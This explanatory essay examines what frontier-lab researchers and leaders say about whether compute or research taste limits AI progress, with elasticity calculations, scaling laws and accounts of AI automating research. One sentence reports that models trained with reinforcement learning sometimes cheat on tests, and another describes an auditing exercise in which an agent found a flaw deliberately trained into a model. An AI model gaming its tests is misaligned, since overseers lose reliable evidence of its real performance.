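# What frontier lab researchers and leaders say about research taste, talent and compute

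## How labs improve their models, and who is speaking

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, several people who build or oversee such models have given different public accounts of what limits their progress. One possible limit is compute, the computing power a lab uses to run experiments, train models and serve users. Another is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test and judging unclear results. If taste matters most, progress might depend on a few exceptional researchers, or a lab might get just as far with many good ones. People who prefer small teams talk about talent density, the share of a team that is highly able and committed.

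In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one reason the subject matters. Economists had forecast an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems and so speed up the research again. Patel wanted to ask people who do the research whether this was plausible. Their answer depends on what limits research. If compute is the limit, a thousand AI systems doing research without rest would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

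The dispute can also be expressed in terms of elasticity, the exponent *a* in "speed of progress = input^*a*", which measures how much faster research goes when one input grows. If the elasticity of compute is 1, doubling compute doubles the speed of research. If it is 0.5, doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes four times the compute.

### Two sources of better models

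A lab can improve its models by training them with more compute or by finding methods that get more capability from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. A method that gives the same result as several times more compute is called a compute multiplier. The gains multiply, so a lab that triples its training compute and finds a twofold multiplier gets roughly what six times the compute would have given it under the old method. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because finding multipliers takes experiments that use it.

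Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest, a model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, explained to Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that the model assigns a probability to each of perhaps 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training rewards it according to the probability it gave the token that came next. The model therefore gets some signal at every token, even when its prediction was mostly wrong.

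The standard score is the loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. They can do this because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its compute, data or size. The simplest form is loss = *k* × compute^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.05, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in November 2025 that companies love this because it is a very low-risk way to invest, as they know that more compute and data will bring something. They have no such assurance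 when they pay researchers to think of something new.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it did. Feedback is much sparser than in pre-training. In a game of chess, it may be only who won. RL took off in language models once labs had tasks with clean, checkable rewards, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, though models sometimes cheat on the tests. The model must also succeed occasionally to have something to learn from, and pre-training makes it capable enough to do so.

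RL's share of compute rose quickly. In the 2025 interview, Patel recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting RL spending at around $1 million, at a time when labs were spending hundreds of millions on pre-training. By that November, Sutskever had gathered that labs were using more compute for RL than for pre-training. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincides with the turn to RL, but we can't tell from timing alone whether it came from better methods or from the extra compute that came with them.

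Amodei sees less of a break between pre-training and RL than most do. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that RL follows the same pattern as pre-training, with scores rising log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things count. These are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. This view puts compute first, but someone still has to find the right objective and the right data, which a lab can't get by buying more compute.

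### One idea's path through a lab

Researchers have plenty of ideas for improving models, such as changes to a model's architecture (its internal layout) that might help it learn faster. Sholto Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini models in 2024, told Patel that many people keep long lists of things to try, and that the hard part is cutting the list down with very imperfect information. Taste therefore matters before any experiment runs. It affects the hit rate, which is the share of tested ideas that work. Bricken called the number of experiments behind one meaningful result "crazy", which suggests that the rate is low.

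The researcher then runs a small test by writing the change into the lab's code, training one small model with it and one without, and comparing the losses. This takes little compute but a fair amount of engineering, because code that supports many people's research at once is complex, which slows everyone down. Douglas had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly writes in a simple notebook program while someone else turns the results into production code.

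If the small model improves, the researcher repeats the test at increasing scale. Douglas pointed to a chart in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where the results of smaller models lie on a smooth curve that extends to the final model's performance. Published curves are the ones that held up as models grew. Douglas said that labs also see all the other curves, which tail off, and that some changes that help a small model hurt a large one.

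Suppose, for example, that the change lowers the loss by 3% in the smallest model, by 2% with ten times the compute and by 1% with a hundred times. The change helps in all three tests, but if the trend continues, the gain will disappear at a thousand times the compute and the change will do harm beyond that. A bug may instead have spoiled the third test, and the idea may be fine. A fourth test would help settle the question, but it would take about nine times as much compute as the first three together. A lab with plenty of compute can run it, while a lab without has to guess, and the better its researchers guess, the less compute it needs. Much of the disagreement over compute and taste is about how far one can substitute for the other in decisions like this.

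An idea that survives goes into a large training run with the other changes the lab has adopted. Mistakes at this stage are very expensive. Douglas, who was at Anthropic by 2025, told Patel that a lab which discovers an error halfway through pre-training has "really messed it up". He compared the decision to launching a spaceship: a crew that waits for a better engine may overtake one that left earlier, so it is better to get the algorithm right before spending heavily. Mistakes do less damage in RL, because a lab can add it in steps. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, saw that it worked, and used about ten times as much compute for its successor, o3.

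How much engineering labour limits progress depends on the team. In 2024 Douglas thought Gemini was limited less by engineering labour than by compute to get a signal from experiments and taste about what to do next. Bricken limited that claim to Gemini. He called the supply of talented engineers a big bottleneck for his own team, which works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

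### How a lab divides its compute

A lab must divide its chips among experiments, large training runs, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Amodei gave Patel a toy model of the split and warned that the numbers were not Anthropic's. In the model, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for serving customers and half for training. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, which leaves $50 billion in profit. A lab that put everything into training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for next year's chips, while one that put everything into serving users would fall behind and lose them.

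He doesn't think a lab fully controls the split, either, because it has to order data centres a year or two before it knows what demand will be. If too few customers come, researchers get the idle chips but the company loses money. If more come than expected, the company does well but research gets less compute.

Patel asked why a lab that believes in fast progress wouldn't give research more than half of its compute. Amodei answered that the returns are log-linear. Going from 50% to 70% would cost an extra $20 billion and provide 1.4 times the training compute, which on a logarithmic scale is about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase. He suggested that the money might do more good in inference or in hiring better engineers. His argument is sound for the size of a training run but less obviously so for experiments, which he groups with training in his toy model, because one experiment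 can reveal a compute multiplier.

Patel had asked Douglas, who distinguished experiments from large runs, a similar question two years earlier: if research is short of compute, why not give experiments a bigger share? Douglas replied that large runs also provide information. A lab that refines its methods only on small models may unknowingly drift towards methods that fail at scale.

Sutskever used the same accounting to argue that SSI's compute disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Rivals raise far more, he told Patel, but much of that money is earmarked for inference, and their researchers also have to support product features and many separate lines of work. Patel countered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever said that the rivals' compute gets fragmented. If SSI spread its $3 billion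 over three years and spent all of it on compute, OpenAI would need to divide its experiments equally among five or six programmes before SSI could match any one of them. That is possible for a company of OpenAI's breadth, but Sutskever gave no figures.

Real figures have been rare, but in 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

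### The speakers

| Speaker | Post at the time | Date | Position in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | Google, on Gemini, mainly on inference | 2024 | Ten times the compute might make Gemini's research five times faster |
| Trenton Bricken | Anthropic, interpretability | 2024, 2025 | Faster engineering means more experiments |
| Sholto Douglas | Anthropic, scaling up RL | 2025 | Get the algorithm right, then spend |
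| Ilya Sutskever | Chief executive of SSI | November 2025 | AI is returning to an "age of research" |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" is probably a year or two away |

These people have seen data that outsiders have not. Pre-training loss is about the most basic number a lab has, but Kaplan says labs rarely share such data. He published Anthropic's curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's. When Douglas talks about lines that tail off, he is describing charts that no lab publishes.

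But people who work at one lab see the others only from outside. Sutskever said his remark about rivals' spending on RL was based on what people say on Twitter. Senior people can also be removed from the research itself. Amodei conceded to Patel that running a company of 2,500 people makes it hard for him to have concrete research insight. Douglas said in 2024 that he had worked primarily on inference, and only partly on the pre-training research Patel was asking about. Researchers' and leaders' reports of what happened on their own teams deserve much more trust than their guesses about the industry.

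They were also talking off the cuff, and some later revised or clarified what they had said. In 2024 Douglas blamed the weakness of AI agents on reliability, because a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will rarely finish a long chain of steps. A year later he told Patel that reliability was probably not the limit, and pointed instead to missing context and the scope of real tasks. Bricken, in the same interview, still thought it was reliability. After Sutskever discussed with Patel how the current approach might stall, he clarified on X, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing.

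Lab researchers and leaders won't discuss some subjects. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about what would let models learn as efficiently as people do, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Amodei declined to give Anthropic's numbers. Douglas, who worked at Google at the time, answered a question about Google's long-context models with "who knows what Google is doing".

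Lab leaders also need to raise money. SSI's founders launched it in 2024 with a pitch to researchers and investors, promising "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). After his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025, Sutskever assured staff and investors that SSI had the compute and team it needed, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a tenfold increase in the lab's compute, and Sutskever said SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". By August, SSI had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

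None of this contradicts what he told Patel, because he had always distinguished the compute needed to prove an idea from the compute needed to build the best system. But any founder who first had few chips and later had many would be expected to say the same. Nvidia looked at the closely guarded research before it invested, which is some evidence in his favour, although Nvidia also sells the chips. Amodei has the opposite incentive, because his company has to raise and spend enormous sums on data centres, and a theory that compute reliably produces capability helps to justify them.

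Full access would not settle the matter, judging by the closest example so far. The evaluator METR spent time inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's how to put it together.

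## Compute: how much more of it would speed up research

In 2024 Sholto Douglas told Patel that most labs were "somewhat compute bound", because there were always more experiments they could run. He compared AI research to biology, where scientists have to grow cells before they can learn from them. When Patel asked him how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for his experiments, Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster".

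Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but it is about 0.7. If speed = compute^*a*, then 10^*a* = 5, which makes *a* about 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times as fast. Patel may have divided five by ten. The two values give similar speedups for a doubling of compute but very different ones for a hundredfold increase.

| Increase in compute | Research speed if *a* = 0.5 | Research speed if *a* = 0.7 |
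|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times |

The bottom row assumes that the exponent stays the same however much compute a lab has, but Douglas gave only one point on the curve. The exponent should fall eventually unless the lab also adds people or AI systems to make sense of the extra results. It's also unclear what he was estimating. Patel had asked about chips for experiments, while Douglas answered for the whole programme, which could also use extra chips to train bigger models. Douglas added "or something like that", so 0.7 is a rough estimate.

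The formula also applies to cuts. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress by having labs move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, the share for capabilities research drops from 64% to 19%, a cut of about 70%. Research would then run at 43% of its old speed if the elasticity is 0.7, and at 54% if it is 0.5, so the cut slows research less when the elasticity is lower. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

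Some of the extra compute would have to go into large runs, because small tests can make an idea look better than it is, as Douglas warned. They can also make one look worse. Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Using a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only part of its network, might help as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by four in a run of 10^25. A lab that could run only the small test would see a 10% gain, which is easy to mistake for noise, and might drop one of its best ideas.

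### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever agrees that compute used to limit research. In the 1990s, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, people had good ideas but such small computers that their demonstrations convinced no one. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when everyone followed the recipe behind GPT-3. He put error bars on the dates. Now, he said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His argument runs as follows:

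1. Pre-training needs more and more data, and the supply is finite.
2. Another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different but would not transform everything.
3. Labs already have enough compute to show that a new idea works.
4. So ideas are the scarce input again.

The shortage of data doesn't prove much by itself, because labs can put their compute into RL instead. Sutskever knows this, but he would hardly call it scaling, and he asks whether it is the most productive use of compute because feedback in RL is so sparse. One improvement he expects is a better value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. If the value function showed after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless, the model could learn from that immediately, without finishing the task. He thinks anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly. Value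 functions would then let RL achieve more with the same compute, which is a reason to expect more from existing methods.

He gave no calculation for the hundredfold claim. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 21%, but we can't tell from that whether people would find the model transformed. He relies instead on his view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another does well after 100 hours and goes on to the better career. In this comparison, more scale would give the first student more practice. If he is right about that, a hundredfold increase would be disappointing, but his opponents dispute it.

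Sutskever cited past research to support the claim that labs have enough compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, needed two GPUs. The inventors of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs in any one experiment, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's. He added that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy thing in the world either. But these ideas all worked, and the figures leave out the failed experiments that came before them, which a lab also has to pay for.

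Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI would pick the next transformer out of 50 ideas, some of which would turn out to be brittle.

By Sutskever's conversion, testing all 50 ideas at the transformer's original scale would take about 100 modern GPUs, which SSI could easily afford with the $3 billion it had raised. As a rough estimate, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, assuming a chip such as Nvidia's H100 runs at 40% of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Fifty such runs would cost $7 billion, more than twice what SSI had raised. Five would cost $700 million, so SSI could afford to test its best ideas at that scale if it knew which they were.

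Elasticity also gives a rough idea of how much SSI's smaller budget would slow its research. Patel gave no source for his figure of $5–6 billion a year for OpenAI's experiments, but Sutskever didn't dispute it. Suppose SSI spent $1 billion a year on experiments and OpenAI $5.5 billion. With an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7, OpenAI's research would go 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast as SSI's, other things being equal. SSI could make up for that if two or three times as many of its experiments paid off, or if OpenAI wasted as much on fragmentation as Sutskever thinks. That would be difficult, but it isn't absurd to expect. Sutskever also accepts that compute becomes a big differentiator when everyone works within the same paradigm, so his argument applies mostly to labs that are trying something different.

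Other lab leaders are less committed either way. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling. It also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need."

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that he still held the view he set out in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which is about AI in general, including robotics and game-playing systems. It lists seven factors he considers important. Only two of them are compute (the raw amount and the length of training), and two others concern data. Amodei doesn't think cleverness beyond this list matters much. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made much the same case a couple of years later in an essay, "The Bitter Lesson".

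Amodei answers Sutskever's worry about generalisation by saying that RL is going through what pre-training went through years ago. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and it predicted other kinds of writing poorly. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of web pages, could do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, which is a crude form of linear regression. Labs began RL with maths contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Amodei expects the same broad generalisation to follow. Sutskever compares adding more training tasks to a student cramming for one exam after another.

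Patel pointed out that no one had published a scaling law for RL like the ones for pre-training. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear results on maths contests and that Anthropic saw the same across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures. Even if he is right, a log-linear curve doesn't settle his disagreement with Sutskever. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute improves results by the same amount, so a hundredfold increase improves them by twice that amount. Amodei and Sutskever could agree on the size of that improvement and still disagree about whether it would transform anything.

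Amodei concedes it is a puzzle that models train on trillions of words when people see far fewer, but he guesses that the difference doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between evolution and human learning, because people inherit a good deal from evolution while a model starts from random numbers.

In 2025 Amodei made a remark that seems to go against the hypothesis. Speaking about industrial espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. It is hard to see why a few lines would be worth so much if clever techniques hardly matter.

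Compute multipliers explain most of the secret's value. If the lines of code halve the compute a model needs, they save a lab $100 million on a planned $200 million training run. They would have saved $500 on each of the $1,000 models that Amodei's group was studying when it first measured scaling trends. The secret is valuable because the lab spends so much on compute, which fits the hypothesis well.

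At the same event, Amodei estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of intelligence about fourfold a year, while spending rose about tenfold. Together these make a fortyfold gain, and better algorithms account for 38% of it on a logarithmic scale. That share is hard to reconcile with the claim that such techniques don't "matter very much", unless most of the improvement comes from things already on his list.

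Much of this progress may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and published model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on fairly easy tests. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better model design as much as 3.7 times. This favours Amodei, since data is on his list. But if the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is less than half the rate he gave. Labs keep their best methods secret, and the experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, where methods that help only in large runs would barely show. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the frontier's progress comes from data.

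### Better methods and the compute that finds them

In December 2026 Kaplan, a colleague of Amodei's, gave algorithms even more of the credit, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

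*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes RL, citing a clarification on Twitter. The figure covers most of the year's models, though Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on the post that the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov also guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third, for example from 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26.

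Kaplan's two statements are compatible because a lab uses compute both to train the final model and to find out how to train it. For example, a lab might spend $5 billion on experiments and discover methods that cut the cost of training a model from $1.4 billion to $140 million. Anyone comparing only the final runs would credit the whole improvement to algorithms, even though the experiments used about 36 times as much compute as the $140 million run.

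A shortage of experimental compute would then slow algorithmic progress. Say one lab makes its methods four times as efficient each year, and a second lab, just as good, has half the compute for experiments. With an elasticity of 0.7, the second lab's research goes at 62% of the speed, and its methods become about 2.3 times as efficient each year. After two years, the first lab's methods are 16 times as efficient as when it started, and the second lab's are about 5.5 times as efficient. With an elasticity of 0.5, the second lab's figure is about 7. In practice the gap would be smaller, since ideas leak and people change jobs.

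Other figures in Kaplan's post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show how much a new method can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. RL had therefore done more for OpenAI's models than better pre-training.

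Sutskever can fairly cite this as a case of research beating scale. The step from o1 to o3 supports Amodei's view better, because a tenfold increase in compute came with another 6.5 points. The two models may differ in other ways, so compute may not account for the whole gain. Still, the new method gave OpenAI something else to scale and gave labs a new use for compute after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes the recent speedup in AI progress largely to models that RL has taught to reason at length, and notes that some keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had in training.

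### Progress since November 2025

AI models were still improving rapidly a year after Sutskever told Patel that what labs were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

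METR's study of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. It found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck ahead. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, because extra research labour had roughly doubled the pace without compute becoming one. He thinks a compute shortage could still slow progress later, and that this was always the more plausible worry.

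Sutskever's prediction can't simply be dismissed as wrong. He gave no date for the petering out, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. He also thought stalled labs could still earn "stupendous" revenue, which makes a stall hard to recognise. The clarification that The Decoder reported days after the interview weakened his claim further, to only that "something important" would be missing. METR's trend can't refute this weaker claim, because a time horizon measures which tasks a model can finish, not how much practice it needed to get there.

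Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase hasn't really been tested either. If Kaplan is right, the progress of 2026 came mainly from better methods, which is roughly what Sutskever meant by an age of research. But labs found those methods by improving the approach he expected to stop producing gains, and they had enormous amounts of compute to do it.

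## Research taste: choosing experiments and reading unclear results

A lab with plenty of compute still needs research taste to choose experiments and interpret the results. People with taste are often also inventive, quick and good at engineering, so telling taste apart from these other strengths takes some care.

Sholto Douglas doesn't think having ideas is the hard part. In 2024 Patel asked him what stood between a long list of ideas and a better model. Much of his answer was about finding out why many ideas that ought to work don't, which he thought was a larger part of the job than most people would expect. A researcher guesses at the cause, designs an experiment to test the guess, and often has to guess again. Douglas said researchers have "headcanon", or private theories, about why certain methods work.

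Engineering is easier to separate from taste. If the story about Alec Radford's notebook is true, OpenAI separated them by having a colleague turn Radford's experiments into production code. That makes sense if Radford's choice of experiments was worth more than his production code. But Douglas's story is hearsay about a company other than his own, and he told it to make a point about speed. Radford may have achieved more partly because working alone in a notebook let him try more ideas.

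Douglas said that the best researchers he had seen could all run small experiments extremely fast, and that "cycle time separates people". Speed gives a researcher more attempts, and taste makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Speed probably also builds taste, since someone who sees ten results a week has more to learn from than someone who sees one. An outsider would struggle to tell from a successful researcher's record how much was due to speed and how much to taste.

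Trenton Bricken said the interpretability team at Anthropic, led by Chris Olah, had far more ideas than it could test, and he described the job as iterating quickly while "ruthlessly prioritizing". Douglas agreed that prioritisation separates a lot of good research from research that fails. For him it means working backwards from the biggest problems in current models and favouring simple solutions, because so much of the field's early theory has broken down. It also means giving up familiar methods. He said people from an academic speciality tend to apply its methods to everything, while the best researchers draw on RL, optimisation theory and knowledge of the hardware.

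### Sutskever's top-down belief

Ilya Sutskever gave Patel a very different account in November 2025, and said he could speak only for himself. He is guided by an "aesthetic of how AI should be", which he gets by thinking about how people are. His first example is the artificial neuron. He reasons that the brain's folds probably don't matter, but it has a great many neurons, so it feels right that a learning machine should have them too. The brain also learns from experience, so a neural network should. He looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, all at once. The more of them he finds, the more he trusts what he calls a top-down belief that something like this has to work.

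Douglas and Sutskever both value simplicity, but Douglas starts from what is wrong with an existing model, while Sutskever starts from an idea of what intelligence must be like. Douglas's method suits a team improving Gemini or Claude. It is less useful to a lab like SSI, which is looking for a different approach and may not have a working model whose faults it can study.

Sutskever explained the value of top-down belief with the example of a failed experiment. When a researcher tries an idea and the model doesn't improve, the idea may be wrong, or it may be right but the code has a bug, and the result looks the same either way. Someone who always trusts the data will drop some correct ideas because of bugs, so researchers also need top-down belief to decide whether to keep debugging.

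Some made-up numbers show how a researcher's initial confidence in an idea can affect whether it is worth trying again after a failure. Suppose a bug spoils 30% of the tests of a good idea, while a bad idea always fails. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the idea is good by 0.3. A researcher who starts out 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1. One failure cuts them to 1.2 to 1, or 55%, so another try is well worth making. A second failure cuts the probability to 26%, and a third to about 10%. A researcher who started at 10% would be at 3% after one failure, and would sensibly move on. The calculation assumes that each attempt uses fresh code, because rerunning the same buggy code would give the researcher no new information.

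Top-down belief can also lead a researcher to persist with a bad idea. Someone who starts out 99% sure would still give the idea a 45% chance after four failures in a row, whether it was good or bad. The experiments can't show whether the 99% was justified. The brain isn't much of a check either, because Sutskever copies the neurons and ignores the folds partly because it "kind of feels right", and someone with different feelings could cite the brain to support a different design. Sutskever's record is excellent, but researchers who persisted with ideas that failed are seldom asked about their taste, so records like his may make top-down belief look more reliable than it is.

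Sutskever's own interest in self-play is a milder case of an attractive idea that fell short. In self-play, models improve by competing with each other. The idea appealed to him because it needs compute but no data. He told Patel that past versions were too narrow and taught mainly skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thinks self-play survives in related methods, such as rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's work.

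A lab can also gain confidence from another lab's success. When one company builds a system that learns as well as a person, Sutskever expects the others to know that something different is possible, "and that is information", though they won't know how the system works. They would then have a much better reason to keep debugging than the first lab did.

### DeepSeek and the limits of the chip

Douglas's best concrete example of taste is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which he discussed with Patel in 2025. The example concerns attention, the part of a language model that uses information from earlier text. For each token the model generates, the chip must fetch stored data about the previous tokens, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. A chip like the H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so much of its computing capacity may sit idle when the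 model processes a long text.

DeepSeek's design stores data in compressed form and does extra calculations to use it. The lab's chips had computation to spare but were short of bandwidth, so the design uses more computation to save bandwidth. American export controls later changed which chips DeepSeek could expect to get, and its designs changed too. A later version of attention saves bandwidth by reading only selected parts of the earlier text, so it relies less on spare computation.

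Douglas reads this as taste because each change addresses a particular constraint, and the designers evidently understood the algorithm and the hardware together. This fits his remark a year earlier that the best researchers know which limits bound a problem. The example is also unusually easy to check, since DeepSeek publishes its designs, and Douglas was praising a competitor. But papers mostly describe the designs that worked, so DeepSeek may have chosen well from the start or may have tried many versions of attention and published the best.

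### What a better hit rate is worth

Douglas compared DeepSeek's taste to that of Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and reported that only about 5% of Shazeer's ideas work. If so few ideas work for one of the field's most admired researchers, taste is far from a reliable sense of what will succeed, though it can still be very valuable.

A researcher with a 5% hit rate has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95^20). With a 10% hit rate, the chance is 88%. The researcher with the 5% rate would need 41 tries to reach 88%, so doubling the hit rate saves about half the compute if every test uses the same amount.

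The same calculation shows how trial and error can replace taste. A lab with twice the compute can run the 41 tests and do as well as the lab with better judgement. SSI has a smaller budget, so it needs a higher hit rate to compensate. Bricken thinks the whole field already works rather like this. In 2024 he described it to Patel as a greedy evolutionary search over possible designs, "no better than evolution". He didn't mean that as an insult; evolution produced the brain without any taste.

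The simple sum leaves out a weakness of trial and error, which is that a lab can misjudge which ideas worked. Suppose a small test passes 80% of good ideas and, through luck or noise, 5% of bad ones. The last column of the table gives the share of passing ideas that are good.

| Hit rate | Chance of a success in 20 tries | Tries needed for an 88% chance | Passing ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
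| 1% | 18% | 210 | 14% |
| 5% | 64% | 41 | 46% |
| 10% | 88% | 20 | 64% |

If a lab tested ideas almost at random and only 1% of them worked, six out of seven apparent successes would be false. Larger tests could identify the real ones, but they take far more compute than small tests. Poor taste in choosing ideas therefore also makes results harder to interpret, and extra compute makes up for it less than the number of additional experiments suggests.

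A hit rate also gives every success equal weight. The transformer was worth more than many small improvements combined, so a researcher who succeeds 5% of the time with ideas like that is better than one who succeeds 20% of the time with minor ones. Douglas didn't say what he counted as one of Shazeer's ideas, or how he judged whether an idea had worked.

### Whether AI can acquire taste

Douglas argued in 2025 that machine-learning research is well suited to RL, because a score such as the loss shows whether an experiment helped. Once a model can carry out research ideas on its own, a lab can have it try many and reward the ones that work, so that it builds up intuition. This follows from his broader view that models do well wherever they get good feedback. He told Patel that AI would probably do Nobel-winning science before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because the steps of scientific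 work offer more "layers of verifiability". Good writing is hard to score, and people are poor judges of answers, partly because they favour long ones.

Bricken gave an example of an AI agent doing something like research. Anthropic gave a version of Claude interpretability tools and asked it to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into another model. The agent questioned the model, looked at what was active inside it, formed hypotheses and tested them until it found the flaw. This takes skill at reading evidence, but people had chosen the question and knew it had an answer.

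*OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and that its coding agents did 3.1 days of work for each human workday. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to the company's GPT-6 Astra, judged it a fully capable AI engineer. These claims are about how much work the systems do and how well they build things, rather than how well they choose research questions, which someone else usually does for an intern.

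*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of the whole research process, from having an idea to interpreting the results. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. The target was to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part of it that counted achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods.

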